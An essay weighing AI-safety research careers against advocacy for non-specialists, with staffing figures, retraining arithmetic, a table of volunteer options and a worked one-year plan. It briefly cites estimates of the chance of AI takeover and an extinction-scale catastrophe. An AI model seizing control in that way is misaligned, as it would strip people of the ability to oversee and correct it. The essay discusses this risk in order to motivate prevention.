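Most people without specialist skills should probably not spend years trying to become AI safety researchers. Someone who already manages staff, runs events or deals with the press can look for the same kind of job in the field. Others will usually do more by giving a few hours a week to an existing group and by contacting their own representatives. The main exceptions are people who have decades of work ahead of them and are good enough at mathematics or programming to test, without much time or money, whether research suits them.

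### How many people do each kind of work

The most detailed public head-count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), estimates that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work in September 2025. Part-timers are counted as fractions of a full-time post. The estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

Few of those 500 people do work that a volunteer could join. McAleese's non-technical list has 45 organisations, and most of them do research or governance work, including the European AI Office (50 staff) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (40). Only nine are labelled "advocacy", with 79 staff between them. Encode, which campaigned for both of California's AI bills, is listed under governance with 7 staff, so the true number of advocates is a little higher.

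These figures are rough. McAleese found the organisations partly with an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on AI safety. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A reader who worked at a research centre credited with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another reader objected that many people, particularly academics, work on AI safety without belonging to an organisation with that label. This omission is probably the largest error. If most of the people left out are researchers, advocates are an even smaller share of the field than these figures suggest.

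Other evidence also suggests that advocacy is short of people. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a count, excluding technical work, of about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. Its author thinks there should be at least as many advocates as researchers. Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work and 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities and found policy advocacy and communication neglected. According to 80,000 Hours, leaders of the field who answered a survey named advocacy as the most under-resourced part of AI safety relative to its importance. Some of these people have a stake in the answer, since the essay's author runs a think tank that does advocacy and Dickens has given money to PauseAI US.

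Suppose that doubling the number of people in either kind of work would do the same amount of good. Each newcomer would then contribute less the more people were already there, so with 600 researchers and 79 advocates, one more advocate would do seven or eight times as much good as one more researcher. But if doubling the advocates did only an eighth as much good as doubling the researchers, that advantage would disappear. We cannot tell from a head-count whether a field is small because people have overlooked it or because the work doesn't achieve much.

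The case for advocacy depends on how much political action could reduce the risk. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated a 45% chance of AI taking over if companies and governments try about as hard as they do now. With a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown, he first put the chance at 7% and later at 19%, as *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports. Even 19% is less than half the original risk. These are one person's guesses, however, and they don't show how much an extra volunteer improves the odds of an agreement.

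### Comparative advantage and the years it takes to retrain

People should choose between jobs by comparative advantage, which takes account of what each person would otherwise be doing. Instead, they often compare themselves with the best person they can think of in each job. Suppose an engineer could produce 10 units of useful research a year or 6 units of useful organising, and an events manager could produce 2 units of research or 4 of organising. If the engineer organises and the manager does research, they produce 8 units (6 + 2). If they swap, they produce 14 (10 + 4), so the manager should organise even though the engineer is better at both jobs.

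Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) that many organisations working on AI risk say their worst shortages include people to handle management, accounting, hiring and finding offices. Mid-career people may underrate themselves for this work. *Scaling organisations making AI go well* notes that the best potential managers are often later in their careers, have less time for courses and conferences, and cannot point to published work as evidence of their judgement.

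Changing jobs also takes time. Todd thinks that people can move into operations, communications or policy jobs within a couple of months, even without a background in AI. But 80,000 Hours is more cautious about advocacy, and suggests that people without relevant experience may first need a year in a legislator's office, public relations or another kind of campaigning. Both estimates are plausible, because Todd is mostly describing people who already have a trade. Research takes longer for anyone starting from scratch. A technical degree takes three or four years and a PhD often another five, although some engineers get useful research jobs without a PhD.

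Spending those years is riskier if AI advances quickly. Todd told Qureshi that forecasters he trusts put the chance of AI starting to automate AI research in 2026 at around 10%, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance by the end of 2028 at 60%. Todd thinks that once this happens, the field might make five years' progress in one, but he also describes scenarios in which progress stalls for decades.

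Suppose retraining as a researcher takes five years, finding a non-technical job takes three months, and people can influence the outcome for only 3, 10 or 30 more years. The table shows how many useful years each choice leaves.

| Years left to influence AI | Useful years as a researcher | Useful years in non-technical work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.75 |
| 30 | 25 | 29.75 |

If the three cases are equally likely, people who retrain average 10 years of research, while those who don't average about 14 years of non-technical work. A year of research must therefore be worth at least 1.4 times as much as a year of non-technical work to justify retraining. If the chances are 60%, 30% and 10%, it must be worth about 1.9 times as much. These figures assume that everyone who retrains gets a research job. If only one in four does, and the others achieve nothing, a year of research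 must be worth about six to eight times as much.

Some people could meet that standard. A student halfway through a mathematics degree needs fewer extra years and has a better chance of a research job. Todd also argues that not everyone should plan for the shortest forecast, because a new graduate has little influence now and more to gain from training, while a senior official can act immediately. The calculation also gives every year equal value, but the last few years before very powerful AI may matter most, which would favour people who are trained by then.

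### Advice from 80,000 Hours and MIRI

80,000 Hours rates advocacy only "sometimes recommended", because success depends so much on the person. It expects advocates to accept partial wins and to adapt their message to people who disagree with them. Anyone who would hate doing that should probably choose something else, even if the field is short of people.

Todd told Qureshi that the three best options for people who keep their present jobs are to donate, spread ideas and build political support for a pause, because companies are unlikely to pause voluntarily. His example of a good use of donations is METR, which tests AI systems and which he says has about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two each quarter. This example is less convincing than his general point, because money would help only if METR can find and train more staff, which may take longer than raising the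 money.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed course more sharply. It spent about two decades on the theory of how to make advanced AI safe. Its *Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) cited Nate Soares's verdict that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI then moved to public communication and policy. Its end-of-year update (2024) argued for the new strategy on the grounds that superintelligence built too early would probably cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, that nobody is close to ready, and that few scientists are saying so frankly to politicians or the public.

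MIRI's change of mind is significant because MIRI had reason to prefer research, which had been its speciality and had attracted its funders. But its conclusion depends on its belief that researchers will not solve the problem in time. Someone who thinks current safety research is going fairly well would have less reason to follow MIRI into outreach.

Its results are mostly appearances by well-known people. According to *Announcing* (2026), MIRI published an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, and Soares joined a public debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who by the end supported a treaty to ban superintelligence. A newcomer could not expect the same invitations, but MIRI's plans offer ordinary people a more realistic part. MIRI (2025) expected to make less new material in 2026 and to help other people explain the danger to their own audiences. MIRI's staff are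 unlikely to reach the readers of a parish newsletter or a trade magazine for nurses without help from one of those readers.

### Is protest a waste of a capable person's time?

Some people in AI safety think that anyone with knowledge of the subject should avoid protests. They say that marches work equally well for bad causes, reduce an argument to what fits on a placard and make it embarrassing for a movement to change its position. They also think that a capable person would do far more good by reading papers, running experiments or talking to colleagues, and that marching suggests someone has nothing better to offer.

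This argument applies more strongly to a researcher who would otherwise spend the afternoon working than to a shop manager who would otherwise have the day off. One more person also makes a march of 30 people 3% bigger, which matters more to a small movement than to a large one, even if neither movement's marches change any votes. Defenders of protest add that people who hear that AI could kill everyone, but never see anyone act as if it were true, may reasonably conclude that the experts don't mean it.

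Protest groups also teach skills that are useful elsewhere. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026) describes a PauseAI conference that included sign-making, a protest, lobbying training and meetings. Its author left with a better opinion of the group and found its strategy more reasonable than expected. The author was also impressed by local organisers who kept following up with their representatives and took their message to festivals. People who dislike PauseAI are unlikely to attend its conference, so this is weak evidence of what outsiders think of the group. But it does suggest that a volunteer could join a group through a march and then spend most of their hours on its less visible work.

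### What AI can take over

Retraining as a researcher becomes even less attractive if AI learns to do research before a person finishes retraining. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and the figure covers all of its AI research, not just safety work.

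Independent evidence is more mixed. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both of the agents' results. This suggests AI is taking over engineering faster than the judgement needed to choose a method and notice when an answer is wrong. Someone starting a five-year course now may be training for the part of the job that AI will do first. But Todd says engineers who check AI-written code are busier than ever, so the training might still be useful to people who become good at checking.

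*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of a think tank, concludes that people should move towards advocacy, because "We can automate the research, but not the consensus." It argues that as AI makes research easier to produce, agreement between people becomes scarcer by comparison.

But persuasion is part of reaching agreement, and AI has become very good at it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A volunteer whose main contribution is well-written arguments now competes with systems that cost little to use. Campaigners can use the same systems, but so can companies that oppose regulation, which have more money to spend on them.

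AI could also make letters to politicians less useful. Suppose 40 people write to a state senator about a bill, and a lobbying firm then uses AI to send 4,000 letters under borrowed names. If the senator's staff can't tell which letters are real, they may ignore them all. Phone calls could also become less useful as artificial voices improve. The experiments that found emails and calls changed legislators' votes were published in 2009 and 2015, when impersonating a constituent took more effort, so they may overstate the effect of a letter now.

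This leaves several things that AI cannot easily supply:

- Votes. A legislator needs people in the district to turn out, and only residents can do that.
- Presence. Someone who takes a morning off to attend a hearing shows how much they care, and staff can see that they exist.
- Trust. People may listen to a colleague they have known for ten years when they would discount a stranger's message, especially if they suspect that a machine wrote it.
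- Testimony. Jacob Coxon's warning carried weight because he had worked at Anthropic and gave up shares to leave. A nurse or teacher can't testify about superintelligence in that way, but can describe how an employer introduced AI and whether anyone checked it.

A volunteer can still use AI to summarise a bill or draft a short briefing, as long as they check every claim. They should put their own name and address on anything they send to a legislator, because the office will want to know who is asking.

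### Options by time available

The table lists the main choices. The last column describes evidence that each activity achieves its immediate aim, such as changing a vote or recruiting someone, because nobody has measured its effect on existential risk.

| Time | Option | Cost | Skill needed | Main way it fails | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | Call or write to your own legislator about one bill | Almost nothing | A clear request | The legislator has already decided | Good for little-known state bills, untested on AI |
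| An hour | Talk to a friend or colleague | Possible awkwardness | Listening | The friend worries but does nothing | Weak |
| An afternoon | Join a peaceful march | Travel | None | Too few people come for anyone to notice | Mixed for large marches, almost none for small ones |
| A few hours a week | Help to run a local group | Room hire, evenings | Reliability | The group folds when one organiser leaves | Moderate, mostly from people's own accounts |
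| A few hours a week | Write for an audience that trusts you | Evenings | Clear prose, checked facts | Hardly anyone reads it | Moderate for small changes in belief, weak for action |
| A few hours a week | Meet legislators and their staff | Time off work, travel | Patience, knowledge of the bill | A poor meeting makes it harder for others to get one | Moderate |
| A full-time job | Operations, events or advocacy | Months of applications, perhaps lower pay | An existing trade | Another applicant would have done it as well | Weak, mostly from employers |
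| Money instead of time | Give to a small group | The gift | Judgement about people | A larger funder would have paid anyway | Weak |

People with only an hour should choose the call if a bill is pending, because it has the best evidence behind it and takes so little time. A conversation is the next best choice. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises people to avoid jargon, ask what the other person already worries about and explain how they became concerned. It also warns that concern without any source of hope leaves people feeling hopeless, and suggests mentioning that they can write to their elected representatives.

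A single conversation won't achieve much. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a study in which ten-minute persuasive conversations on the doorstep shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. It recommends repeated conversations, ideally with several people who don't seem to be working together.

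Responding to a public consultation is another option for someone with a free evening. The United Nations received 1,534 written submissions when it invited comments for its Global Dialogue on AI governance. According to the essay, an exact-word search found 15 that mentioned superintelligence and one that mentioned "takeover". After a reader objected, the author accepted that about 7% raised something close to loss of control, though under 1% discussed extinction or permanent disempowerment. Another submission on these risks would be unusual, but an official might not read it.

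Volunteers who prefer talking to strangers can use *Get Involved*, a guide to a local outreach project. It lists activities from holding a sign for 15 to 30 minutes to running a booth at an event for half a day, and it tells volunteers not to debate, endorse candidates or make up statistics. It also includes an opening line, although the Center for AI Safety advises against scripts. A nervous beginner may need the line for the first few conversations but should drop it after that.

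Some people could do paid work in the time they would otherwise volunteer, and donate the earnings. Someone who takes home $40 an hour and works five extra hours a week would have $10,000 to give after 50 weeks. If a small group can use that to hire an experienced organiser for 300 hours, the gift probably does more good than 250 hours of volunteering by a beginner. The organiser can't replace the donor as a constituent, so the donor should still make the phone calls. Donors should also ask the safety-washing questions of any group that takes money from the AI industry.

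A full-time job is the hardest option to get. 80,000 Hours calls advocacy a small job market and says it is easier to move from government into advocacy than the other way round, so someone who can choose between the two should usually start in government. New groups may create more advocacy jobs. Humans in Control, a grassroots organisation that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, aims to make AI safeguards a serious issue in the 2028 US election and has been looking for volunteers as well as donors.

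### A year at five hours a week

Suppose a school administrator in an American state capital can give five hours a week for 50 weeks, or 250 hours in total. She writes well, has organised parents' evenings for years and has never met a politician. She is choosing between writing articles, starting a local group and contacting lawmakers.

She spends the first five weeks (25 hours) reading an introduction to AI risk, looking up which AI bills her state legislature will consider and asking two advocacy groups what they would do with more help. If either group has an urgent job that fits her, she should take it and skip the rest of this plan.

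If not, she can try all three options for 20 hours each over the next 12 weeks. She writes down beforehand what would count as a good result and gives a copy to a friend, because people who have spent 100 hours on something can usually find a reason to continue.

| Trial | What 20 hours pays for | She continues if |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Two articles, for the local paper and a teachers' newsletter | An editor asks for another, or five strangers do what an article suggested |
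| Local group | Three evening meetings at the library | Five people come to the third meeting and two take on a task |
| Lawmakers | Requests to the six offices that represent her, and a meeting with any that agrees | At least one office meets her and answers a follow-up question |

The six offices are those of her state representative, state senator, member of Congress, two US senators and governor. Trying all six matters because she might otherwise drop a promising option through bad luck. If each office has a 30% chance of agreeing to meet her, she has a 34% chance of getting no meetings if she approaches three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), but a 12% chance if she approaches all six.

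The hours she spends trying each option also do some good. Suppose one of the three options suits her and produces 3 units of good an hour, while the others produce 1, and she can't guess which is which. If she picks one at random for the remaining 225 hours, she can expect 375 units. If she tries all three, the 60 hours of trials produce 100 units. If the trials then identify the best option, the last 165 hours produce 495, for a total of 595. If they identify it only half the time, she can expect a total of 430. If they don't help her choose, she can expect 375, the same as picking at random. These estimates ignore the time lost in starting three things, which is a reason to keep each trial simple.

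Suppose the local paper prints one article and nobody responds. Four people come to the third meeting, one short of her target. An aide to her state representative meets with her and later writes to ask how a bill on AI incident reporting would work. By her own rules, she should concentrate on lawmakers.

She is good at running meetings and may want to continue with the group anyway, but sixteen fortnightly meetings at six hours each would take 96 of her remaining hours. If six people joined and each gave two hours a month for eight months, they would also contribute 96 hours, so she would only break even in the first year. The group might still be worthwhile if it continued after she left, or if its members lived in districts that she cannot influence herself. It would take less time to invite the four attendees to her next meeting with the aide, so that the office hears the same request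 from several constituents.

She records where each office stands on the four-level scale from *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, whose lowest level is awareness of the problem. If no office has moved up a level by week 34, after three or four contacts, she stops and gives the remaining 80 hours to an established group. If one has, she continues to the end of the year and then asks the aide whether her visits made a difference. An aide may be too polite to say no, so a co-sponsored bill or a question at a hearing would be better evidence.

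If an experienced group tells her that her meetings are confusing the offices it works with, she should coordinate with it or withdraw. 80,000 Hours warns that one badly run meeting can damage other advocates' access or credibility. She should also stop campaigning early if the bill's text changes so much that she no longer thinks it would help. Even if the bill passes, she won't know whether her campaigning made a difference.

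### The costs to the person

Thinking about human extinction every week can make people anxious or hopeless. Todd told Qureshi that he finds the situation frightening and expects it to feel more overwhelming as change speeds up, but that he is less stressed when he feels he is doing his part. Doing their part may help many people in the same way, but Todd has a secure place in the field and colleagues to share the worry with. A volunteer who reads every new warning alone might feel worse for being involved. They would lose very little by following the news less closely, because one bill or one group rarely needs daily attention.

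Advocates also get few signs that they are succeeding. The head of the think tank behind *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* has often wondered whether the work was pointless, and estimates that perhaps five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about these risks, while doing far too much else. Groups that small lose much of their capacity when one person burns out. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* notes that university groups easily fall apart without strong organisers. Someone who starts a group should therefore find a second organiser before adding more events, and keep to the hours they set at the start.

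80,000 Hours also tells would-be advocates to expect cynicism and even intimidation from powerful opponents, and says the work needs a thick skin. Anyone who might later want a government job should be careful about what they post, because government employers will check. An arrest at a protest could be a bigger obstacle than an angry post. Speaking publicly about an employer's use of AI is riskier still, and employees should get legal advice first.

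The biggest financial risk is quitting a job too early. A person convinced that superintelligence is three years away may leave a career, drop out of university or stop saving for retirement. If it takes 30 years instead, they will have made a large sacrifice because of a wrong forecast, and may have less to contribute. It is safer to apply for jobs while still employed and to make only changes that would be tolerable if AI developed slowly. Rejections will probably be common, since research fellowships and popular vacancies attract far more applicants than they can accept. A rejection from one of these is weak evidence about whether the applicant could be useful elsewhere, and it doesn't affect their ability to contact their representative.
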